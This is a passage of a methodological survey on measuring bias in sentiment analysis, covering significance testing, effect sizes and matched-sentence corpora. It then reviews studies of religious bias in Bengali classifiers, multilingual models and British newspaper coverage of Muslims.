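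A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a gap this large. If the system had no bias, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Six differences allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, and only four of them give a gap of 0.25 or more in either direction. The p-value, the probability of such a gap by chance alone, is 4/64, or about 6%. This is above the usual limit of 5%, even though five of the six differences are negative. With five pairs, no result could get below that limit, because the smallest possible p-value would be 2/32, also about 6%. Longer lists have too many combinations to try them all, so a program tries a random sample. *PowerBench* (2026), an audit of how language models respond to requests that would shift power, used 5,000 random rearrangements for one of its tests.

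Cohen's d is a common measure of the size of the gap, which the p-value doesn't show. It is the gap divided by a standard deviation, and by convention an absolute value of 0.8 or more is large. Here d is −1.2 with the standard deviation of the six differences and −1.7 with the pooled standard deviation of the two groups of words. Testers should report which standard deviation they used. They should also report the gap itself, because if a system gives nearly all words the same score, even a gap of 0.01 can have a large d.

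Testing single words works well for a sentiment lexicon, because a program that uses the lexicon adds up these same word scores to score a sentence. It works less well for a sentiment classifier, which is trained on whole reviews or posts. A lone word may give the classifier so little evidence that the score mostly reflects how common each label was in training. Some classifiers also have no neutral label, so they have to label "library" positive or negative.

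A single word also has no context to show which meaning is intended, so a classifier's score for "church" might reflect a meaning that is rare in the texts it will process. A difference between the scores of single words is a reason to test those words in sentences, where the difference may shrink or disappear.

### Matched sentences

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which became a model for many later tests. It has 8,640 English sentences made from 11 patterns. Seven patterns combine a person with one of 20 emotion words, as in "This woman made me feel angry". The other four express no emotion, as in "I saw Ebony in the market". Each pattern is filled in with 60 names or phrases for a person: 20 phrases such as "my mother" and "my father", 20 first names common among African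 Americans, and 20 common among European Americans.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus to test 219 entries from 50 teams in a competition to predict the sentiment or emotion of tweets. The teams had to score the sentences without knowing their purpose, so they could not adjust their systems to pass. For each system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made 1,584 comparisons for gender and 144 for race. Each race comparison was between the average scores for the two sets of names.

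A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

A large t means that the differences are consistent relative to their spread. These are the results for the 36 systems that predicted sentiment:

| | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for women, or for African American names | 22 | 4 |
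| Higher scores for men, or for European American names | 9 | 29 |
| No significant difference | 5 | 3 |

The differences were usually small, averaging at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 in systems with a significant bias, although the largest for a single pair was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say that whether 0.03 matters depends on the application, and that a longer text may mention several such words, which could add to the effect.

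The systems without a significant difference were not necessarily fairer, because their scores still changed with gender but the changes cancelled out. Among those that predicted anger, sentences about women scored 0.042 higher on average in the pairs where they scored higher, and 0.043 lower in the pairs where they scored lower. These changes were smaller, at 0.019 and 0.014, in the systems that gave significantly higher anger scores to sentences about women. Most of the systems without a significant difference also did badly on the competition's real tweets.

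A tester can keep positive and negative differences from cancelling out by averaging their sizes without their signs. *PowerBench* uses both signed and unsigned averages, because opposite biases in different models also cancel out in a signed average. But an unsigned average is above zero even if the differences are pure noise, so the tester has to compare it with what chance would produce.

The average difference also does not show whether many pairs differ slightly or a few differ greatly. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). On that scale, the average difference is 0.12 if 12 of every 100 pairs differ by one step and the others not at all. It is also 0.12 if only three pairs differ, each by four steps, but then the system has labelled one sentence in each of those pairs very positive and the other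 very negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore tabulated how often each label changed to each other label.

### Combined identities

A system might score sentences about Muslims and sentences about women fairly on average but still give lower scores to sentences about Muslim women. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) develops a way to test for bias against such combinations of groups, using race and gender. It also introduces four new versions of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Two compare Latino with Anglo names, in English and Spanish, and two compare Arab with Anglo names, in English and Arabic. Each English set has 8,640 sentences, the Spanish set has 8,460 and the Arabic set has 8,040. The translated sets are smaller because some English emotion words share a translation.

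For the original English names, their equation is:

score = b₀ + b₁ × Black + b₂ × woman + b₃ × Black × woman

"Black" and "woman" are 1 if the sentence mentions such a person and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of a Black name, b₂ is the effect of a woman's name, and b₃ is whatever a Black woman's name adds beyond those two effects. Câmara and colleagues used beta regression, a method for scores between 0 and 1. These are their results for anger in three pretrained language models:

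| Model | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.008 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.041 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.014 | 0.018 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | −0.001 | 0.003 | −0.004 | −0.002 |

The value of b₃ is negative in every row, so all three models give sentences about Black women lower anger scores than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. Câmara and colleagues conclude that the models rate these sentences as less angry, contrary to a common stereotype. But the sum, which compares Black women with white men, is positive for multilingual BERT, meaning that it rates sentences about Black women as angrier. A tester who wants to know how a system treats Muslim women likewise needs both the sum and b₃.

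The coefficients also may not be differences in score. Beta regression usually models the log-odds of the average score, in which case a coefficient of 0.06 would change a score of 0.5 by only about 0.015. The published equation leaves out the conversion to log-odds, so the sizes of the coefficients are hard to interpret.

### Several groups at once

A test of religions usually has more than two groups, and there are several ways to turn their scores into one number. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and found that 22 of the 26 measures they identified belonged to three families. Suppose sentences about three religions have average scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.1:

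| Family | What it compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Every group with every other group | (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.20 |
| Background | Each group with the overall average (0.03) | (0.17 + 0.03 + 0.13) / 3 | 0.11 |
| Multi-group | All groups together, here by their range | 0.2 − (−0.1) | 0.30 |

All three results are correct, so a bias of 0.11 for one system and 0.30 for another can be compared only if both figures come from the same measure. The background can also be the score for control words. Czarnowska and colleagues advise reporting each group's result as well, since a single number can hide severe bias against one of many groups.

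Some widely used measures add up each group's difference from the average without dividing by the number of groups. If every group is 0.1 away from the average, such a measure gives 0.3 for three religions and 1.0 for ten. Ratios can also be misleading. An error rate that rises from 1% to 2% has doubled, while one that rises from 50% to 60% has grown by only a fifth but affects ten times as many additional texts.

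### Names in sentences that settle the label

Short handwritten patterns don't represent real text well. For each of their tasks, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences that were more varied, in a journalistic style and with a placeholder for the name. The correct label is meant to be the same whichever name is inserted. For example, if a country's funding claims collapse as soon as its partners try to verify them, the claims are not credible, whichever country it is. A model that changes its answer with the name is relying on something other than the surrounding text.

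Elbouanani and colleagues tested 16 language models with the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies. For sentiment, they took the probability that a model gave to each label and calculated the expected label weight:

raw score = 3 × P(positive) + 2 × P(neutral) + 1 × P(negative)

They then standardised this score against the scores of all other names in the same sentence:

standardised score = (raw score − average for all names) / standard deviation for all names

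A name's bias score is the average of its standardised scores over all sentences. The following example uses three invented parties and the sentence "Auditors called X's budget careless and dishonest":

| Party | P(positive) | P(neutral) | P(negative) | Raw score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.25 | +1.22 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | −1.22 |

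The average raw score is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.082, so party A gets (1.25 − 1.15) / 0.082 = +1.22. All three sentences would get the label "negative", so comparing only the labels would show no difference. One sentence is weak evidence of bias, because A might get the lowest score in the next one. But if A scores above average in most of 1,000 sentences, its bias score stays positive.

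Standardising puts easy and difficult sentences on the same scale, but it hides how much the scores changed. Raw scores of 1.151, 1.150 and 1.149 would have given the same standardised scores. Standardised scores also depend on which names are in the test, and they average zero in each sentence. A bias score of zero therefore means that the model treats a name like the average name in the test, which may not be how it should treat it.

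Effect sizes calculated from such scores need similar care. The average bias scores of two political groups in the audit differ by only 0.09, but Cohen's d is a large 0.96 because averaging over so many sentences left little variation within each group. The difference is consistent, but in a typical sentence it is small compared with the spread among names.

It is also doubtful that the wording always determines the label. Even with the best prompts, the models' average F1 score was only 0.77 for politicians and 0.65 for companies. Some of these errors are probably due to weaknesses in the models. But one task is to classify an ethical lapse as minor, a conflict of interest or in need of investigation, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

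Elbouanani and colleagues checked whether sentences written by GPT-5.1 give the same results as real text. They took news reports, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements, replaced the names with a placeholder, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite details that revealed who the text was about. They then compared each name's bias score in these texts with its score in purely synthetic sentences. Across seven models and three languages, the correlations for politicians in news texts ranged from 0.70 to 0.98. The lowest correlation overall was 0.57, for one model on English fact-checked statements.

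The correlation is good evidence that synthetic sentences put names in roughly the right order. It doesn't show that the gaps are the right size, because it would be just as high if every gap were twice as large in synthetic text. GPT-5.1 had also edited some of the real sentences, which may have made the two sets more alike.

### What a small list can miss

Suppose a tester has 20 word pairs, scored on a scale from −1 to 1, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the score gap, its typical sampling error, is 0.3/√20 = 0.067. Multiplying this by 2.09, the t-distribution's value for 20 pairs, gives a 95% interval of about ±0.14. If the measured gap is −0.10, the interval runs from −0.24 to +0.04. Because the interval includes zero, the result isn't significant, but it is still compatible with a serious bias.

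| True gap | Chance that 20 pairs miss it | Pairs needed to reduce that chance to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19% | 20 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 34 |
| 0.10 | 71% | 73 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 285 |

The English and German list has only 12 pairs. Without the four that compare refugees and fighters with their controls, eight remain, and the interval would be about ±0.25.

A test with low power has only a small chance of detecting a gap that exists. The competition entries that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested are an example. With all 1,584 gender comparisons, 167 of the 219 systems had a significant difference, but only 29 did with the 44 comparisons from sentences without emotion words. The average differences were about as large in the smaller set, so most of the other 138 systems were probably still biased and the smaller test had too little power to detect it.

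"No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean "no difference". To show that a gap is small, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester decides beforehand what size of gap would be harmless, say anything between −0.1 and +0.1. The system passes if the 90% interval for its gap lies entirely within those limits. (A 90% interval is enough because the test checks each limit separately at the 5% level.)

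With 20 pairs, the 90% interval is ±0.12, so no system could pass, even with a measured gap of zero. With 100 pairs, the interval is ±0.05, and a system with a measured gap of −0.02 would pass because its interval runs from −0.07 to +0.03. A gap can also be statistically significant but harmless by this standard, for instance if its interval runs from −0.05 to −0.01.

Choosing the limits is the hard part. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shaded a band of 3% of the scale in their charts but called this choice arbitrary, since even a gap within it may be unacceptable in some applications. A monitoring service could choose its limit by working out how large a gap would reverse its ranking of two parties. Whatever the limit, passing the test shows only that the gap is small for words and sentences like those tested.

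### Many tests and repeated sentences

If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and the system is completely fair, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad made 438 comparisons, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

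Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. With 20 word pairs and ten comparisons, a measured gap would have to exceed about 0.21 to count as statistically significant, compared with 0.14 for a single comparison. It is usually better to choose one main comparison in advance and use the others to decide what to test next.

Câmara and colleagues estimated 300 coefficients and describe no correction for multiple tests. But more than 60 of the coefficients have p-values of 0.01 or less, when chance would produce about three, so the number of tests doesn't explain their results. They also treat thousands of sentences made from 11 patterns as if they were independent, which is a more serious concern.

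Suppose a tester puts 20 word pairs into ten sentences each and gets 200 differences. If the system dislikes "mosque", all ten differences for that word will tend to be negative, so they amount to fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. The effective sample size is:

effective number = total number / [1 + (number per word pair − 1) × correlation]

If differences for the same word pair have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 differences carry as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36, independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a language model's judgements, had 8,387 scores for 63 items. The correlation between scores for the same item was only 0.066, but it reduced the effective number of scores to below 900.

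One solution is to average the ten differences for each word pair and test the 20 averages. Elbouanani and colleagues likewise averaged the results for each name before testing, because their audit produced 1.9 billion data points, enough to make almost any difference significant. Another solution is a mixed model, a regression that estimates separately how much scores vary between words and between sentences.

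Running the same sentence through a prompted model many times doesn't solve the problem either. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing which brands language models recommend, notes that repeated answers from one model are not independent. It recommends deciding how much data to collect by simulating the planned experiment many times with a mixed-effects model and counting how often the analysis finds the gap.

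Using one sentence pattern for every word creates a different problem, because the pattern itself may affect the scores. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded seven patterns from the Equity Evaluation Corpus to make 40 new versions with much the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes her feel sad" became "She is feeling sad due to the situation". For 13 of the 40 versions, the test led to a different conclusion about the same classifier.

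However, only one of those verdicts reversed direction. In nine cases a significant bias became insignificant, and in three an insignificant bias became significant. A p-value only has to move from 0.04 to 0.06 for a bias to lose significance, so the verdicts may have changed more than the gaps did. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models, with larger changes to the sentences.

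Newer models have the same weakness. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. When the same question was worded in five ways, the answer changed in 17.1% of cases. Some of this was random variation, since 6.3% of answers changed when the models were asked the identical question three times, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings.

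Gan and colleagues also compared ways to divide 200 responses per model among prompts. They checked each test against the model's average result over 360 prompts, which differed in task, role, tone and wording. A test that used a single prompt was off by 10.63 percentage points, while one that spread the responses at random over all the prompts was off by 1.86. The single-prompt test also put two models in the wrong order 20.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the other test. For sentiment scores, this suggests using many different sentences a few times each, as long as every sentence is tested with both words of a pair.

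### Gaps in error rates

A score gap doesn't show how many texts get the wrong label. Suppose a service labels everything below −0.2 as negative, and its scores for neutral sentences about libraries are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. If the same sentences score 0.1 lower when they are about mosques, the service labels a quarter of them negative. With a cut-off of −0.4, the same gap would change no labels.

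The error rate in this example is the false positive rate for negativity, the share of non-negative texts that the system labels as negative. The false negative rate is the share of negative texts that it misses. A system can have equal false positive rates for two groups but unequal false negative rates, so the tester has to decide which error does more harm. A filter that hides hostile comments silences people when it makes false positives and leaves abuse online when it makes false negatives. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one measure based on labels and one based on probabilities. The latter can detect changes too small to alter a label.

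In the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, most names hardly affected F1. The best name raised it by only 0.009, while the worst, North Korea, lowered it by 0.10. Names with unusually high bias scores also tended to lower F1, so favouring a name causes errors too. Replacing every name with "X" made no significant difference overall, but these sentences were meant to be clear without the name, so masking could do more harm in ordinary text.

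All these measures concern texts *about* a group. A system can also make more errors on texts written *by* a group. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that the two problems can be unrelated. In their thought experiment, people from the south use "northern" as an insult, while northerners never use the word. A classifier correctly learns that "northern" is negative in these texts. If a developer makes the classifier treat the word as neutral, northerners gain nothing because the word never appears in their texts, and the classifier misses some of the negative texts by southerners.

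The argument depends on people rarely using the name of their own group. Cabello and colleagues find little support in social science for assuming that people use their group's name more often than outsiders do, or use it differently. But that assumption seems plausible for religious words, since people who attend a mosque have more occasion to write about it than most others do. A low score for "mosque" would then affect their texts most. To check this, a tester would need to compare error rates on texts by worshippers and by other people, using reference judgements for both.

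## What tests of religious words have found

Word choice in Bengali can reveal a writer's religion even in a sentence that doesn't mention religion. Hindus usually call an elder sister *didi*, while Muslims call her *apa*, so "I talked to elder sister yesterday" has a Hindu and a Muslim version with the same meaning. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) report that one sentiment tool scored the Hindu version 0.000032 and the Muslim version 0.99 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

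This gap is far larger than the ones reporters found in Google's service, but it comes from one sentence and one tool. Das and colleagues ran 13 tools on thousands of sentences, and the overall results are much less clear-cut.

Tests of religious words are rare. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed papers published up to the end of 2024 and counted fewer than ten bias tests in Bengali, which more than 260 million people speak, and 30 in Chinese.

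### Thirteen Bengali tools

In November 2022, Das and colleagues searched GitHub and the Python Package Index, websites where programmers share code, for Bengali sentiment classifiers. They found 33 tools and kept the 13 that worked or came with enough code and data to rebuild. Most of the 13 were made by one programmer or a small team. Four came already trained, and the researchers trained the other nine. The results therefore apply to free tools of that time and may not hold for commercial services.

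The main test set has 11,724 matched pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about Hindus and one about Muslims. The sentences come from encyclopedias, literature, laws and Human Rights Watch material, or from handwritten patterns. Another 1,200 sentences suggest a religion only through personal names and words for relatives, such as *didi* and *apa*. These aren't in pairs, so the researchers drew equal-sized random samples of Hindu and Muslim sentences, averaged the scores in each sample, and added the two averages to the data as an extra pair.

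The overall results therefore come almost entirely from sentences that name a religion. They show how the tools treat texts about Hindus and Muslims, but very little about how the tools treat each group's everyday vocabulary.

Das and colleagues compared the scores using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve. The test ranks the differences within pairs by size and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If four pairs differ by −0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and +0.2, the negative differences have ranks 4, 3 and 1, totaling 8, and the positive one has rank 2. A very uneven split over many pairs is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers set a strict p-value limit of 0.0025, divided the data into ten parts, and called a tool biased only if at least eight parts gave a significant result.

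| Sentences with lower scores | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Hindu, consistently | 5 |
| Muslim, consistently | 4 |
| Hindu, but only in three of the ten parts | 1 |
| Muslim, but only in four of the ten parts | 1 |
| Neither, in any part | 2 |

The tool from the "elder sister" example is one of the four that consistently gave *Muslim* sentences lower scores, although the example alone suggests the opposite bias. One possible reason for the example's result is that "Didi" is also the nickname of Mamata Banerjee, who became chief minister of West Bengal in 2011, so the training texts may have contained angry comments about her. The researchers didn't test this, but it shows how a word for a relative can get a score for reasons unrelated to religion.

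It is also unclear how large the biases are, because Das and colleagues published charts of the scores but no table of average gaps. Each of the ten parts contains about 1,170 pairs, enough to make even a very small gap statistically significant. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average gap of about 0.01 would usually be significant. The researchers also note that their religious sentences vary little in structure and vocabulary, so the pairs aren't independent and the p-values are probably too low.

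For sentences about any one group, average scores also differed significantly between nearly all of the 78 possible pairs of tools. A company that switched tools could see its sentiment figures for Hindus or Muslims change even if the text it analyzed stayed the same.

### The colonial reading

Das and colleagues interpret their results through the history of Bengal. They borrow the phrase "colonial impulse" from Dourish and Mainwaring, who use it for technology that assumes one standard fits everyone, reduces people to simple categories and ranks cultures. British rule deepened the division between Hindus and Muslims, and in 1947 the British partitioned Bengal along religious lines. When printing arrived, the dialect of upper-caste Hindu landlords in the west became the standard language. People came to associate the eastern dialect with peasants, refugees, Muslims and lower castes. According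 to Das and colleagues, the sentiment tools revive these colonial hierarchies.

The results don't fit the idea that the tools inherited that ranking, which should have led them to score Hindus and Indians higher. Of the nine tools with a consistent religious bias, five gave Hindus the lower scores. Ten of the 13 tools consistently scored sentences about Bangladeshis higher than sentences about Indians, and two did the reverse.

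Das and colleagues tested for bias in both directions because earlier research pointed both ways, and they didn't predict that the tools would favor Hindus. They interpret any consistent ranking of Hindus and Muslims as continuing a division that colonial rule made worse. But that interpretation would fit if all nine tools were biased against Hindus, all nine against Muslims, or some against each, so the scores can't count as evidence for it. Nine coin tosses would split five to four, in either direction, about half the time.

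The history helps explain why a bias between these two groups could do harm. Das and colleagues point out that Bengali users already distrust moderators from the other community, and a biased sentiment tool in an automatic moderation system could give them good reason for that distrust.

A simpler explanation for the mixed results is that each classifier learned accidental associations from its own training texts. Three of the same researchers later provided a way to test this. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, collected 19 Bengali sentiment datasets with an average of 16,415 labelled texts. They used each dataset to train two classifiers, one built on mBERT, a model pretrained on 104 languages, and one built on BanglaBERT, a model pretrained specifically for Bengali. They then tested all 38 classifiers with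 the same sentences as before:

| Higher scores for | mBERT | BanglaBERT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Hindus | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Neither consistently | 1 | 5 | 6 |

For four of the 19 datasets, the direction of the bias reversed when the researchers changed the pretrained model. One of these datasets favoured Muslims with mBERT and Hindus with BanglaBERT, and the other three did the opposite. The pretrained model must have contributed to the reversal, because the labelled texts and the history of Bengal were the same in both cases.

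However, a split of 23 to 9 is more lopsided than chance would usually produce, and eight datasets favoured Muslims with both pretrained models while only one favoured Hindus with both. Most of the developers who answered a survey were Muslim men from Bangladesh. Their datasets may contain more everyday writing about Muslims and mention Hindus mainly in news about conflict, but nobody has checked.

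Neither study found a significant link between a developer's religion and the direction of the bias, but neither was likely to detect one. In the first study, the developers of seven tools gave their religion. Hindus had made two of these, and both tools gave Hindus higher scores. That would happen by chance about one time in seven, so it neither establishes nor rules out a link. The second study had replies for 12 datasets, but the developers varied too little for a useful comparison.

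In the second study, 32 of the 38 classifiers had a consistent difference in scores between Hindus and Muslims, but only 12 had a consistent link between religion and the positive or negative label. In many classifiers, the gap in scores was probably too small to change many labels.

A classifier with a small average gap can still make large errors on individual sentences. One of the mBERT classifiers scored "Water is an important element of the environment" at 0.98 when the word for water was *pani*, which is usual in Bangladesh, and at 0.11 when it was *jol*, which is usual among Bengalis in India. Das and colleagues treat this as nationality bias. But most Bangladeshis are Muslims and most Bengalis in India are Hindus, so the same error would also affect Muslims and Hindus unequally.

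Both Bengali studies compare one religion only with the other, without control words, so they can't show which group's scores are wrong.

### Six belief groups in five languages

Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, tested sentiment analysis in English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew. They adapted 57 English sentence patterns from Czarnowska and colleagues and filled them with words for Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Hinduism, Buddhism and atheism. Each pattern had one version about a woman and one about a man, which makes 684 sentences per language. One professional translated the sentences into each language, and other native speakers checked the translations.

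The researchers trained mBERT and XLM-R, another multilingual model, to classify sentiment in all five languages. They used the probability of a positive label as the score. Scores differed significantly between the belief groups, but no group scored high or low in every language and model. For example, XLM-R scored atheists relatively high in Spanish but not in English. Levy and colleagues present most scores for individual religions only in charts.

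They also compared what they call the majority religion of each language with the other groups. These are the average differences, with the figure for sentences about women first and men second:

| Language | Majority religion | mBERT: others minus majority | XLM-R: others minus majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Christianity | −0.08 / −0.11 | −0.08 / −0.07 |
| Spanish | Christianity | −0.04 / −0.04 | −0.11 / −0.09 |
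| Italian | Christianity | −0.08 / −0.09 | −0.11 / −0.12 |
| Chinese | Buddhism | −0.01 / −0.01 | −0.05 / −0.07 |

All 16 figures are negative, and Levy and colleagues conclude that the models favour the religion that is dominant in each language's culture. This may be right, but word frequency could also explain the result. The researchers chose the majority religion by counting mentions in each language's Wikipedia, so its words are also the most common. A common word appears in many ordinary contexts, so its score may not fall as low as that of a rare word that occurs mainly in news about conflict.

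The speakers of three of the four languages also have the same majority religion, so Chinese is the only real test of whether the favoured religion changes with the language. In mBERT, the difference for Chinese is close to zero. If Buddhism also scores high in English, its high score in Chinese has little to do with Chinese culture.

The XLM-R figures also conflict with another table in the paper, which gives the spread (standard deviation) of XLM-R's scores across the six groups as only 0.010 for English sentences about women. With that spread, one group could score at most about 0.03 above the average of the other five, but the reported difference is 0.08. At least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. The mBERT figures don't have this conflict, so they are safer to use.

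Levy and colleagues then found that training mBERT on labelled texts in all five languages, rather than in one, increased the spread between belief groups in every language. Averaged over the sentences about women and men, the spread rose from 0.05 to 0.10 in Chinese and from 0.16 to 0.23 in Hebrew, but by only about 0.01 in Spanish and Italian. Mixing languages in pretraining had no consistent effect.

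The cause may be the kind of text rather than the number of languages. The English, Spanish and Chinese texts were Amazon reviews, the Italian ones were tweets and hotel reviews, and the Hebrew ones were comments on politicians' Facebook pages. People are more likely to argue about religion in comments to politicians than in product reviews. When the researchers trained a model only on the Amazon reviews in three languages, the differences in scores shrank.

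### What tests of language models measure instead

Levy and colleagues also asked BLOOM, an open language model, whether their sentences were positive, negative or neutral. With the neutral sentences left out, BLOOM was right for 85% of the English sentences about religion but only 52% of the Chinese ones, hardly better than guessing. They didn't compare its results for different religions. Elbouanani and colleagues measured sentiment in newer models, but for politicians, countries and companies. Several recent tests cover religion in language models, but they measure stereotypes or the content of answers, so they can't show what sentiment score a model would give to "mosque".

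In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) audited six language models with 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. A third of the posts contain a stereotype about Christians or Muslims, and the model has to choose which group belongs in the sentence. Three native speakers had to agree that a post contained a stereotype. Sun translated only the search terms, so the posts keep their original wording.

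Each model made every choice ten times. If it picked the stereotypical answer X times, the score for the post is:

imbalance = |X − 5| / 5

Seven stereotypical choices out of ten give 0.4, and so do three. The score therefore measures how one-sided the choices are but not which group they favour. Religion had the highest average imbalance of the three categories in every language:

| | English | French | Spanish | German |
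|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Race | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Religion also ranked highest in all 24 combinations of model and language. This is weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be, because all six models answered the same posts. If the religious posts in a language contained stronger clues than the others, that would show up in every model's results. The posts also differ between languages, so the higher figure for German may come from what people discuss on German Reddit.

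Random choices would give an average imbalance of 0.25, because ten coin tosses rarely split exactly five to five, so the English figures are about what guessing would produce. Averaged over the three categories, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 0.25 in nearly every language. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model is fair, because Sun varied the order of the two answers, and if each came first exactly five times, a model that always picked the first answer would score a perfect 0.

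Sun calls these results descriptive, and they need replication. In the posts from Mexico, Claude 3 Opus scored exactly 0.011 below GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored exactly 0.011 above it, for each of gender, race and religion. Such even differences between three separate models are surprising. All six models in the audit are also several generations old.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a broader test of bias against Muslims. (This Mohammad is not the one who made the NRC lexicons.) It builds on a 2021 experiment by Abid and others, in which about two thirds of GPT-3's completions of "Two Muslims walked into a" were violent. The test has 1,200 prompts, each in a Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular version. The model may have to continue a sentence, reason step by step, or act as an assistant that screens job applicants, loan requests, refugee claims or online posts.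 Some prompts include recent news about conflicts, to check whether the news makes the answers worse, and a third of them also exist in Arabic.

One type of prompt in MIRAGE comes close to sentiment analysis. The model summarises a neutral event, and the researchers check whether the summary becomes more negative when the person in it is a Muslim. However, MIRAGE has no usable results yet. The paper gives percentages for six models but describes its numbers as placeholders and its charts as illustrative.

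Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether 27 models mention religion when people ask for advice on matters such as grief or marriage. The models mentioned it less often than people seem to expect, based on a survey of Americans. However, a model that rarely brings up religion could still score religious words fairly.

### Press coverage of Muslims

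The tests above use sentences that researchers can control. A low score for real news is harder to interpret, because the articles may be hostile to Muslims or report grim events, or the system may score the vocabulary too low.

van der Veen and Bleich (2025), in *The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning*, scored 318,437 British newspaper articles from 1996 to 2016 that contained "Islam", "Muslim", "Moslem" or a word beginning with one of these. They averaged the results of eight sentiment lexicons and adjusted for nearby words such as "not" and "very". They then set the zero point at the average of more than 100,000 ordinary British and American news articles, and used the standard deviation of those articles as the unit.

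The average article about Muslims or Islam scored −1.07. Van der Veen and Bleich point out that this is about as negative as the average film review with the lowest possible rating, which scored −1.11 by the same method. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a news report may only be describing a grim event, not expressing dislike as such a review does.

The lexicons themselves could also lower the score. Suppose an article mentions Muslims six times and a lexicon scores the word at −0.5. If the other words add up to −9, the total is −12, and a quarter of the negativity comes from that word. Averaging eight lexicons weakens the effect of one bad entry, but not of an entry that most of them share. Comparing the articles with ordinary news doesn't correct for this, because ordinary articles seldom contain the word. The simplest check is to delete the search words from the lexicons and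 score everything again, as the vaccine researchers did. The paper's main text doesn't report such a check.

Comparisons within the collection are more reliable, because a bad entry for "Muslim" affects all the newspapers. These are the average scores before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabloids | −1.12 | −1.46 | −0.34 |
| Broadsheets | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.00 |

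A fixed error in the lexicons would lower the scores in both periods, so it can't easily explain why the tabloids' scores fell while the broadsheets' stayed the same. Van der Veen and Bleich also show that this difference almost disappears if each article counts only as positive or negative, because the main change was in how negative the negative articles were.

The error may not cancel completely, though. The method divides each article's score by its length, so one mention of "Muslim" counts three times as much in a 300-word story as in a 900-word one. If tabloid stories are shorter or mention Muslims more often, an entry that wrongly scores the word as negative lowers their scores more.

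Newspapers' general tone also explains part of the difference between their scores for articles about Muslims. The *Daily Mail* and its Sunday edition scored −1.07 for these articles, and the *Observer*, a Sunday broadsheet, scored −0.77. But the *Mail* was more negative overall, averaging about −0.20 across all its articles in the periods that van der Veen and Bleich sampled between 2001 and 2010, compared with about −0.08 for the *Observer*. Subtracting each paper's overall average reduces the difference from 0.30 to about 0.18.

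Other researchers have tried to separate the subject of an article from its tone. *A survey of methods to ease the development of highly multilingual text* (2014) describes how the news-monitoring system EMM ignores sentiment words that also define a topic, such as "disaster" and "flood" in news about natural disasters. EMM also counts only sentiment words close to the name of the person or organisation. In English, up to six words on either side worked best. This distance limit would help with the British articles, many of which may mention Islam only in passing. But a list of topic words for news about Muslims would probably include "terrorist", and ignoring that word would hide some of the hostility as well as the effect of the subject.

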